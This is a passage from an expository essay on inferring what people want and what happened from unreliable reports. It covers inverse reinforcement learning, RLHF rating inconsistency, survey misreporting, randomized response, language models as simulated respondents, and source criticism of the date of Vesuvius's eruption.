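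Sequences of choices add another ambiguity. Suppose the commuter sometimes walks to work through a market, and the analyst adds 5 points to the reward for entering it and subtracts 5 for leaving it. Every complete walk has the same total as before, so the altered reward predicts the same behaviour. The analyst therefore can't tell whether the commuter likes entering the market and dislikes leaving it, or is indifferent to both. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), adjustments of this general kind are the only ambiguity left if the analyst already knows how noisy the choices are, what each action leads to, and how much less the person values later rewards than immediate ones.

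Researchers usually remove the ambiguity with an assumption, such as that one action always has a value of zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. It may then mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Some of these predictions are still reliable, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour.

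The same review describes a case where researchers could treat the goal as known. A professional tennis player who is serving gains 1 by winning the game and 0 by losing it. The researchers could therefore infer from the players' choices of serve how the players believed each strategy affected their chances of winning. We don't know Nora's goal or how well she pursues it.

### Goals and errors of judgement

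Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this problem is. Here are two accounts of Nora:

- She wants to smoke, and does whatever serves her wants best.
- She wants not to smoke, and does whatever serves her wants worst.

Both predict that she will light the next cigarette, and every one after it.

In the paper's terms, a *planner* p turns a reward function R into a *policy* π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in each situation. We observe π = p(R) and want to recover R. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

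(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

so the reversed pair fits the behaviour exactly as well. A preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, doesn't help. A program that describes the reversed pair needs only a couple of minus signs more than one that describes the original.

Two other accounts are simpler still. In one, Nora wants nothing and merely acts out her policy. In the other, she wants exactly what she does at each moment, so every cigarette she smokes has a reward of 1 and every alternative 0. Either account takes little more work to write down than the policy itself. Most people would say that Nora wants to stop smoking, plans fairly sensibly, and sometimes gives in to cravings. That account has to specify when she gives in and how much worse off that leaves her, which requires information beyond the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that Occam's razor probably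 favours the implausible accounts over the sensible one. They present this as a conjecture because they could not prove it without a formal definition of a sensible account, which nobody has.

More observation would not solve the problem, because the argument already assumes that we know Nora's whole policy, including what she would say if asked. Her words therefore help only if we assume that people tend to tell the truth about what they want, since her remark to the doctor also fits the possibility that she wants to smoke and says the opposite.

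Presumably nobody is as perverse as the second Nora, so we could assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, just as the analyst assumed that Ada, Ben and Cal did better than chance at answering questions. This would rule out only her, and not the Nora who wants every cigarette she smokes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such assumption is necessary. They call it *normative*, because it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. They add that people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

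Another reply is that many tasks don't require the distinction. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a program that only has to imitate somebody can use an inferred reward that doesn't match the person's true intentions. A shop can order the right number of cigarettes without knowing whether Nora regrets buying them. But a doctor, or a computer assistant told to help her, needs to know, because the two accounts call for opposite actions.

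A system that learns from language can also draw on how people use the word "want", which already contains normative assumptions, for instance when they say that someone wants to stop but can't. Bengio and colleagues expect a fact to keep its ordinary meaning because it has to fit many different statements. A reversed meaning of "want" would clash with most of what people write about wanting, which probably rules out the perverse Nora. To answer the harder question of whether a particular cigarette is a pleasure or a lapse, the system would have to rely on what people commonly say about smokers, which may not be true of Nora.

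### Ratings are also communication acts

Developers of chatbots try to learn what people want by asking them to rate replies or choose between them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a *reward model* learns to predict these judgements, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A rating is an act of communication, even though it looks like a measurement. The developers observe that a person gave a reply 87 points out of 100, but not whether the person preferred that reply, or in what respect.

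Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings from people around the world, one participant saw the message "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, because people give them without having an opinion. Another participant saw the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice and rated it 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a *constructed preference*, one that people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. This participant might have found the reply balanced one time and evasive the other.

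In PRISM, the same person's ratings of two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, the figure was 36% for requests that were similar in meaning. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Part of the difference may come from the upper limit of the scale, because someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent.

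What people say they want only partly predicts how they rate replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the two for 1,396 PRISM participants, who said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated replies from 21 models. The strongest influence on ratings was length, which the survey had not asked about. Among replies to the same message, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100.

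Chen and colleagues first measured the seven qualities by features of the text. For safety, for example, they counted cautious phrases. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the matching feature. But they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. So the statements were informative, but the researchers could detect this only with a measure close to what people had meant. More specific remarks were informative too, since people who asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

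Even so, the best use of personal information improved predictions of which reply a participant would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Participants typically had six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes well. Changes in participants' stated wishes are a less likely explanation for the small gain. When *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of the participants what they had written roughly 22 months earlier, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, but seeing their old answers may have encouraged them to agree.

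### What happens to differences between raters

Most reward models give each reply a single score for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what that score represents when raters differ. *Hidden context* is the paper's term for anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how they understood the instructions.

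Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the raters have high incomes and lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 points (the points are invented). The average effect is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. A reward model that uses the noisy-rationality formula, with β set to 1, therefore gives the mention a score of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out. It treats a real disagreement as if one typical person had wavered.

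If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average effect would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard method recovers this order when the hidden differences affect every reply in the same way, as random slips of attention might.

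With more than two replies, the standard method ranks them by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a rater prefers a reply to one of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven of the comparisons, blue six and green two, so the reward model scores red highest although most people put blue first. Without green, blue would beat red three to two. Adding or removing a third reply that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other two wins.

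*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the exact match with Borda count holds under idealised conditions, and that the finished chatbot also depends on the model its makers started from. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how bad the result can get, using the ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to what each method achieves in the worst case. When β is large, this ratio is at least about β for standard RLHF and about β/2 for an alternative called Nash learning.

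Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without giving the model the criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model rated the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The figure was 13.4% for a model that predicted a range and judged each reply by the bottom of it. This model recognised helpful replies with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

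A wide range shows developers that raters disagree, but not why. The raters might want different things or have read the question differently. They might also have had to choose between several acceptable replies, a possibility that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) emphasises. If they do want different things, rating data cannot settle whose wants should count for more, because that is an evaluative question.

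### Checking answers against records

For some behaviour, researchers can compare what people say with a record of what they did. American election offices record who voted, but not whom they voted for. In 2012, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere and Eitan Hersh published the first fifty-state comparison of survey answers with these records. Many people who had not voted said they had, especially those who were interested in politics and had advantages such as education. Respondents did not misreport in this way on questions without a more respectable answer, such as race.

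The false claims distort comparisons between groups as well as the total. In this invented example, everyone who voted says so:

| | Voted | Said they voted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 graduates | 70 | 90 |
| 100 others | 50 | 60 |

The survey puts turnout at 75% when it is really 60%, and shows a 30-point gap between graduates and others when the real gap is 20 points. A larger survey would have the same errors, but its estimates would look more precise.

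Records have errors too. Researchers match people to the files by details such as name and address, and may fail to find a voter who has moved or changed their name. That voter then looks like a non-voter who lied. Matthew Berent, Jon Krosnick and Arthur Lupia argued in 2016 that such failures explain much of the apparent lying, and that surveys overstate turnout largely because people who agree to take them are more likely to vote. Ansolabehere and Hersh had concluded that faulty records could not account for the pattern they found. If people lie, the researcher should doubt their answers, but if voters are more willing to take surveys, the researcher should look for the people who refused.

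### Randomized response

Where no record exists, a researcher can make it safer to tell the truth. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomized response*. Suppose we want to know how many officials have taken a bribe. Each official draws a card without showing it to anyone. With probability 0.75 the card reads "I have taken a bribe", and otherwise it reads "I have never taken a bribe". The official says only whether the sentence on the card is true. A "yes" isn't a confession, because it could come from an official who has never taken a bribe and drew the second card.

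If π is the share of officials who have taken a bribe, the share who say "yes" should be

0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π

When 35% of officials say "yes", the estimated share who have taken a bribe is π = (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 20%. The researcher gets this estimate without learning which officials took bribes. A "yes" raises the probability that a particular official took one from 20% to only 0.75 × 0.2 / 0.35 = 43%.

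The cards set the chance of "yes" from an innocent official at exactly 25%, whereas ordinary testimony rarely shows how often people would make a claim if it were false. But the cards also make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 officials, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a direct question answered honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take nearly six times as many officials.

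The calculation also assumes that people follow the instructions. If one official in ten ignored the card and always said "no", the share of "yes" answers would fall from 35% to 31.5%, and the estimate from 20% to 13%. The method can still be better than asking directly. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested several techniques after a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi, where they could compare the estimates with the official count. Direct questions clearly understated the vote against the measure, and randomized response was among the methods that came closest. But people have to draw the cards before they answer, so the method can't correct the letters, posts and old surveys that make up a language model's training text.

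### Whether a measure fits its name

A voter file can show whether somebody voted, but no file records whether they are conscientious or trust the government. For these constructs, researchers ask about *construct validity*, which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Consistent answers do not guarantee it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would be consistent, but the average of their ratings would not measure either quality.

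Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers should measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose that some employees fill in a questionnaire about their own conscientiousness and sociability, and that their colleagues rate them on both traits. The correlations (invented here) might be:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness: questionnaire and colleagues | 0.30 |
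| Sociability: questionnaire and colleagues | 0.45 |
| The two traits, both from the questionnaire | 0.50 |
| The two traits, both from colleagues | 0.20 |
| One trait from the questionnaire, the other from colleagues | 0.10 |

The questionnaire and the colleagues' ratings agree better about the same trait than about different traits, so the scores contain information about each trait. But the questionnaire's scores for conscientiousness and sociability resemble each other more than either resembles the colleagues' ratings. The questionnaire probably also measures how people fill in questionnaires, including how much they want to look good. A second questionnaire would share this error, so its agreement with the first would be weaker evidence than a colleague's agreement, just as copied reports are weaker evidence than independent ones.

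Chen and colleagues made a similar check with the chatbot ratings by pairing each stated priority with other people's perceptions of a different quality, such as a concern for safety with perceived creativity. The average association was close to zero (−0.06, against 0.93 for the correct pairs), which suggests that people's statements referred to particular qualities and not only to liking good replies.

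### Language models as survey respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask language models to answer as people would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024) describes a project in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. A model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer surveys and behave in experiments. The researchers first used GPT-4o and have since added Claude Opus 5.5.

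According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the simulations scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, compared with about 70% for simulations that used only demographic facts. The researchers calculated these scores by dividing each model's accuracy by the participant's own consistency in answering the same questions two weeks apart. If somebody repeated 80% of their answers and the model matched 68%, the model would score 85%.

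Models have also predicted the responses of groups well. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports on a method that turns a model's free-text replies into ratings. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked the products by people's intention to buy them about 90% as reliably as repeating the survey would. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that GPT-4's predictions for 70 experiments correlated at 0.91 with the measured effects. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of 400 cases without interviews, though the questions came from families of surveys that it had seen in training.

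A model that predicts a group's answers well doesn't necessarily predict an individual's. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested how well four models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict individuals' answers from demographic details alone. They compared the models with simple statistical predictors, including a table of the most common answer among people with the same details. On American attitudes, the best models only tied with the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the statistical baseline.

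The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their answers. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. These results don't apply to simulations based on interviews, which give the model far more information about each person.

On sensitive subjects, models may add a bias of their own. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that simulated and human answers differ more on questions about race and gender than on neutral ones, and that models tend to give socially approved answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds that simulated samples can match the average answer and still get the relationships between variables wrong. For this reason, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*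 (2026) concludes that researchers should check each model against human data for each hypothesis.

A model could match people's answers perfectly and still be wrong about the people, because some answers are false. Joon Sung Park told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that in his project "the participants' answers basically become our ground truth". This is reasonable if the aim is to predict answers. But someone who falsely tells an interviewer that they voted will probably tell the survey the same thing, so the model can match the survey by repeating the false claim. Campbell and Fiske would have counted the interview and the survey as one method, since both rely on what people say about themselves. The economic games in Park's project provide somewhat different evidence because they record choices, though a choice in a short game may not reflect what the person would do at work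 or at home.

In the invented turnout example, a model that simulated the survey perfectly would estimate that 90% of graduates and 60% of the others had voted. Those estimates would match the survey but be wrong by 20 points for graduates and 10 for the others. A model that distinguished what these people say from what they did would still have 90% of simulated graduates answer yes to "Did you vote?", but would estimate that only 70% of graduates had voted.

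## Reconstructing past events from conflicting sources

Historians have to work with whatever documents and objects survive, whereas survey researchers can sometimes ask a respondent again. Over several centuries, historians have developed a routine for judging this evidence, called *source criticism*. It deals with the same unknowns as Dawid and Skene's model, although historians rarely write them as numbers.

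The eruption of Vesuvius that buried Pompeii illustrates the routine well, because scholars agree on the year, AD 79, but not on the month. The only eyewitness account known to survive is in two letters by Pliny the Younger, a Roman statesman who saw the eruption as a teenager. Blakemore (2026), in *When was Pompeii really destroyed?*, dates the letters to about AD 108, nearly 30 years after the eruption. The traditional text of the letters gives the date of the eruption as 24 August. In 2018, archaeologists reported an October date written in charcoal on a wall in Pompeii, and many people concluded that the city was still standing in the autumn of AD 79.

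### Five questions for a source

Each question historians ask about a source corresponds to part of a probabilistic model. As before, R is the report and X is the claim.

| Historian's question | Quantity in the model | Pliny's letters |
|---|---|---|
| When and where did somebody make it? | The probability that the record is what it appears to be | Written about AD 108, but only copies survive |
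| How could the author know? | P(R given X) and P(R given not X) | He saw the eruption, but heard about his uncle's death from others |
| What did the author copy? | Whether errors are conditionally independent | Nothing that we know of, but later scribes copied each other |
| What did the author want? | A latent motive that changes P(R given not X) | To honour his uncle |
| What do independent sources and physical remains suggest? | The product of their likelihood ratios | A later historian, an inscription, coins and fruit |

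Knowing when and where a source was written can be enough to settle a case. In 1440, Lorenzo Valla showed that a decree in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope power over western Europe contained Latin that nobody used in Constantine's time. The decree was a forgery, so it no longer mattered what its author knew about Constantine's wishes.

Reliability can also vary within a single letter. Pliny's uncle sailed towards the eruption and died at Stabiae, south of Pompeii. Pliny heard this part of the story from survivors, and he had a motive to make his uncle look brave. Neither problem much affects the month he gives for the eruption, since he witnessed it himself and had no obvious reason to change the date. An analyst who gave the whole letter one reliability score would trust the account of the uncle's last hours too much or the date too little.

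Another Roman historian, Cassius Dio, wrote more than a century later that the eruption happened in *phthinoporon*, which translators usually render as "autumn". Zuchtriegel, Comegna and colleagues (2024), in *La data della distruzione di Pompei*, point out that autumn began around 8 August for the Romans. Dio's word therefore fits both Pliny's August date and an October one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

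### Seventy-nine manuscripts and one letter

Pliny's original letter is lost, so scholars reconstruct its text from medieval copies by drawing a family tree of the manuscripts. As with Dong and colleagues' bookshops, an unusual mistake shared by two manuscripts suggests copying, often from a lost common ancestor. If one surviving manuscript is simply a copy of another, editors set it aside because it adds no information about the original.

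Pedar Foss, a classicist at DePauw University, spent nine years on the family tree of the manuscripts of Pliny's letters. He says in *The Bo(u)lder Question* that earlier studies used about 25 manuscripts, while he examined 79 and analysed some 170,000 data points on their different readings. The oldest manuscripts all date the eruption of Vesuvius to the ninth day before the first of September, which is 24 August because the Romans counted both the first and last days.

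Foss traces the competing dates to a scribe in the 1420s who confused an "n" with a "u". The Latin for "ninth" begins *non*, and with the wrong letter it looks like *nou* or *nov*, which readers took for November. The mistake reached the second printed edition in 1474 and spread from there. By the twentieth century, seven dates were in circulation.

The most popular alternative, 24 October, appears in no manuscript and is even more recent. According to Zuchtriegel and colleagues, two scholars proposed it in 1929 by combining "ninth" with "November", apparently without noticing that these were two readings of the same word.

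The agreement of the older manuscripts is excellent evidence of what their common ancestor said, because they belong to two branches that separated early. Suppose each branch had a 90% chance of preserving the date, and otherwise ended up with one of 50 equally likely wrong dates (these figures, like all the probabilities for Vesuvius below, are only illustrations). The chance that both preserved it is 0.81, and the chance that both have the same wrong date is 0.1 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.0002.

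But the common ancestor may have been wrong. If someone miscopied the date before the branches separated, or if Pliny misremembered it, every later manuscript could inherit the mistake. The 79 manuscripts therefore count as one source on the eruption. An analyst who treated them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 each, would multiply the odds by 1.5⁷⁹, or about 80 trillion.

Zuchtriegel and colleagues think it unlikely that Pliny was wrong, because people usually remember traumatic events very accurately. That may be too optimistic. In a study published in 1992, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students how they had heard about the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, first the next day and then more than two years later. Many confidently gave a different story the second time.

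Writers still make copying mistakes. Blakemore's article once gives the traditional date as "August 4" and calls Foss "Voss". If a later article repeated both mistakes, we could be fairly sure its writer had taken them from Blakemore's.

### When agreement is strong evidence

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker built a general account of history on this kind of reasoning in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004). He argues that historians mainly infer common causes. When several sources share details, historians ask whether the details have a common cause or each source came up with them separately. If separate invention is very improbable, they ask what the common cause was. The best answer is usually the event itself when the witnesses had no contact with each other, but for Pliny's manuscripts it is an older manuscript. Historians can't distinguish these cases from agreement alone, so they trace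 the copying first.

In 1748, David Hume wrote that testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied in 1767 that we often accept reports of very improbable events. For example, readers reasonably believe a newspaper's report of the winning number in a large lottery, even though that number was far less likely to be drawn than the newspaper was to make a misprint.

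Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through two examples in 1814 that show when each of them is right. In both, a witness who is right nine times in ten reports an event that had a probability of 1 in 1,000.

- An urn contains the numbers 1 to 1,000, and the witness says that somebody drew number 79. The probability of a true report is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. A false report could name any of 999 numbers, so the probability of wrongly hearing "79" is 0.999 × 0.1 / 999 = 0.0001. The report is 90% likely to be true.
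- An urn contains 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness says that somebody drew the white ball. A true report again has a probability of 0.0009. But anyone who is wrong about a black ball has to say "white", so a false report has a probability of 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999. The report is less than 1% likely to be true.

Price's lottery resembles the numbered urn, because mistakes would be spread over many numbers. Hume's miracles are more like the white ball, because mistaken or dishonest witnesses tend to report the same miracle. Independent witnesses can still make an unlikely event probable. Each one who says "white" multiplies the odds of a white ball by 9, so four witnesses raise its probability to 87%. If three of the four only repeat what the other said, the probability stays below 1%.

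Pliny's date is more like the numbered urn, since a forgetful author could have named many other days. The scribes' mistakes were less varied, because "n" and "u" look alike in medieval handwriting.

### A date in charcoal

The inscription reported in 2018 contains the date "XVI K NOV", the sixteenth day before the first of November, or 17 October, but no year. The Pompeii Archaeological Park said 24 October was now the more plausible date of the eruption (Euronews, 2018). A scientist quoted by INGV, Italy's volcanology institute, said scholars had debated the August date since the eighteenth century because it did not fit finds such as autumn fruit and heavy tunics. In its announcement, the institute called the inscription definitive proof that the August date was wrong.

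The argument was that charcoal rubs off easily, so the writing could hardly have lasted since October 78. To see how much depends on this, suppose that somebody was equally likely to write such a date in any October, and let s be the chance that it stayed legible for another year. If Vesuvius erupted after 17 October 79, the archaeologists could have found a date from 79, one from 78 with probability s, one from 77 with probability s², and so on. If it erupted in August, the date from 79 is impossible. The likelihood ratio in favour of the later eruption is

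(1 + s + s² + …) / (s + s² + …) = 1/s

If s is 5%, the inscription favours the later eruption by 20 to 1. If s is 50%, it favours it by only 2 to 1. (The formula ignores the small difference between ten months and a year.)

Zuchtriegel, the park's director, and his colleagues tested how long charcoal lasts. On 17 October 2023, they wrote "XVI K NOV 2023" on the same wall with oak charcoal and photographed it every month. On 24 August 2024 it was still perfectly legible, and the darker strokes looked recent. A temporary roof kept the rain off, as the house's own roof would have done. They found separately that a soft brush, dry sponges and damp cotton all removed charcoal from the plaster easily. So the writing could last ten months if nobody touched it, but the experiment couldn't measure how often people in a Roman house brushed against a wall or cleaned it.

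Massimo Osanna, who first published the inscription, had also argued that builders were about to redecorate the room. Zuchtriegel and colleagues think the plaster was already final. Its lowest strip was unfinished, probably because a new floor would have covered it, and there were none of the tools or heaps of lime found in other Pompeian houses under repair. The work may have stopped for a year or more.

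Two coins once seemed to rule out an August eruption, because their inscriptions appeared to include a title that the emperor Titus did not yet have in early September. The numismatist Richard Abdy found the coins too worn to read with certainty. He added that if the August date is right, both coins reached Pompeii remarkably soon, within two months of minting, so they still slightly favour a later date.

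Infobae's *Nuevos hallazgos reabren el debate sobre el verdadero día de la destrucción* (2026) presents the archaeobotanist Jess Venner's case for an October eruption. She points to carbonised pomegranates, which ripen in the area from late September, and to sealed wine jars, which suggest that the grape harvest was over. But the main find is about a tonne of pomegranates in a warehouse at nearby Oplontis, and according to Zuchtriegel and colleagues it consists almost entirely of peel. Merchants may have stored the peel for months to dye cloth, or shipped it from elsewhere. The packing between the layers contained both peach stones and chestnut shells, which most people would place in different seasons. The plant remains are also not independent evidence, since an unusually early harvest would have affected several fruits at once.

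The table combines this evidence, starting from even odds between 24 August and a date after 17 October. Each entry multiplies the odds in favour of 24 August.

| Evidence | As many people saw it in 2018 | After the work of 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny's letter | 2 | 19 |
| Charcoal date | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| Coins | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plant remains | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Final odds on August | 1 to 60 | 3.2 to 1 |
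| Probability of August | 2% | 76% |

People gave the letter little weight in 2018 because they thought the manuscripts gave different months. The figure of 19 assumes that the text would give August with probability 0.95 if the eruption happened in August, and 0.05 if it happened after 17 October. The result is still sensitive to s. Someone who accepts everything else in the right-hand column but sets s at 5%, because they think the residents would almost certainly have wiped the wall clean, gets 24% instead of 76%.

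Foss (2024), in *Director General of Pompeii supports Aug. 24 date for the Eruption*, says that scholars now generally accept his conclusion about what Pliny wrote. The park's website calls all the other dates "pure invention". But Zuchtriegel and colleagues add that Pliny himself could have been wrong. If archaeologists disprove his date, they will have no written alternative, and 24 October will be no more likely than the days around it. Infobae nevertheless repeated in May 2026 that the manuscripts give three dates, and Klein (2026), in *Why the Date of Pompeii's Destruction Is Still Debated*, describes the question as open. The volcanologist Claudio Scarpati told Blakemore that laboratory methods can narrow down a year but not a month, so they won't settle it.

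### Objections to the numbers

Many historians would accept the reasoning in the table but not the figures. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, considered the calculation of witnesses' credibility a disgrace to mathematics, because we can learn so little about a particular witness from an average rate of truthfulness. For Pliny, we would first have to choose which group to average over, such as Roman senators, people recalling an event after 30 years, or nephews writing about a famous uncle. Each group would give a different rate, and nobody has measured any of these rates.

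The calculation also covers only the listed possibilities. The table compares August with late October or November, but Bluewin's *Researchers puzzle over exact date of Pompeii's demise* notes that some researchers argue for a period beginning in September. A September eruption would fit the coins and some of the fruit, and including it would lower the probabilities of the other two dates.

In *The Idea of History* (1946), the philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood criticised "scissors-and-paste" history, in which the historian collects statements from authorities and decides which to accept. He thought good historians ask new questions and then discover what counts as evidence. The Vesuvius case supports him. Pliny's letter counts for much more in the table's right-hand column because Foss asked how a November date had got into the books, a question no formula would have produced.

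Numbers can also make a disagreement look more precise than it is. In 2003, the philosopher Richard Swinburne used Bayes' rule to argue that the probability that Jesus rose from the dead was about 97%. In 2014, the historian Richard Carrier used the same rule to argue that Jesus had no more than about a one in three chance of having existed. Both calculations can be arithmetically correct, because the conclusions depend mostly on the probabilities each author put in.

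This is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but less of a reason to avoid the calculation. A historian who writes that the charcoal "could not have lasted" is also estimating s, but without giving a value or saying how much the conclusion depends on it. Writing the estimate down showed which experiment was worth doing. A range, such as 24% to 76%, also describes the state of the Vesuvius debate better than either figure alone.

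### What survives

All these methods start from the surviving evidence, which is not a random sample of what happened. People write down only some events, their heirs keep only some of the papers, and libraries scan only some of what is kept.

Suppose a factory's owners wrote 200 letters about a strike and its workers wrote 800. The company's archive keeps 100 of the owners' letters, and the workers' families keep 40 of the workers'. A library then scans 60 of the owners' letters and 10 of the workers'. The owners wrote 20% of the original letters but 86% of the scanned ones. A language model trained on the scans would learn mostly what the owners thought of the strike.

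If we know these rates, we can correct the balance by counting each worker's letter 80 times and each owner's letter 3.3 times. But this uses ten workers' letters to represent 800, and it assumes that the lost letters were similar to the surviving ones. If families burned letters that admitted to sabotage, the surviving letters will mislead us however we weight them. Archives that open later sometimes supply the missing information.

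The weight of a source's silence about an event depends on how likely that silence would be if the event had happened, compared with if it hadn't. Pliny's two letters about the eruption of Vesuvius never mention Pompeii, but this is hardly evidence that the city survived, because Tacitus had asked him about his uncle, who died somewhere else.

The eruption also affected which writing survived at Pompeii. Charcoal writing normally disappears from walls, but the ash preserved whatever was still legible on the day of the eruption. The walls therefore contain far more writing from the city's last months than from earlier years, which is why s matters so much.

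### Restoring inscriptions

Machine learning can help to read damaged inscriptions. In 2025, Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues described Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions, in *Nature*. They trained it on about 176,000 inscriptions to fill gaps in a text, estimate its date and place of origin, and find similar inscriptions for comparison.

To test the restorations, the researchers hid legible letters. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct text was among Aeneas's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time, or 58% when the model didn't know the length of the gap. It chose the right Roman province out of 62 for 72% of the inscriptions, and its dates were on average about 13 years from the ranges historians had given. In a trial with 23 historians, the similar inscriptions Aeneas found were useful starting points for research in 90% of cases.

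The model's restorations can be checked against the hidden letters, but most of the dates are scholars' estimates, so the dating score partly measures agreement with scholars. A model of this kind is probably best at restoring standard phrases, such as the opening of an epitaph, while historians often care most about the unusual parts. A dataset should therefore label a restored passage as the model's suggestion. If the passage were recorded as the text on the stone, later researchers could mistake it for independent evidence of the phrases that the model had learned to predict. The model also would not help determine whether somebody wrote the charcoal date in 78 or 79.

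### Tests of historical knowledge

Researchers have also tested general language models on history. The best-known benchmark, HiST-LLM, uses the Seshat Global History Databank, in which researchers record facts about past societies, such as whether a state had professional soldiers. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes it as having 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. The possible answers are "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", so a correct answer depends on both the fact and whether experts have direct evidence for it.

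In 2024, Jakob Hauser and colleagues tested seven models. The models' scores, which give each of the four answers equal weight, ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46% for GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing would score 25% on average. Models did better on earlier periods, and the more advanced ones did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

Those models are now very old, and their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. *Reasoning4Sciences* notes that researchers have not systematically evaluated dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks. Newer benchmarks suggest that some difficulties remain. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions about China's imperial examinations, and even the strongest struggled with complex research questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) cites a French benchmark on which models did worse with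 material from outside the English-speaking world, as one would expect if the training text had been through the same filters as the strikers' letters.

### Models that stop in 1913

An ordinary language model is trained on text that includes how past events turned out, and this affects its descriptions of how people thought at the time. Some researchers therefore train models only on text from before a chosen year. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913.

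Most methods of turning such a model into a chatbot would bring in modern ideas, because modern people or models write the example answers. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents. The answers could contain only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Modern models helped write and select the questions.

To check the cut-off, they collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how improbable a description of each event was under each model. Under the historical models, the descriptions became more improbable around the cut-off and stayed so afterwards, while a modern model showed no such rise. They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. An answer met the relaxed standard if it added correct information, and the strict standard if it also gave the right year.

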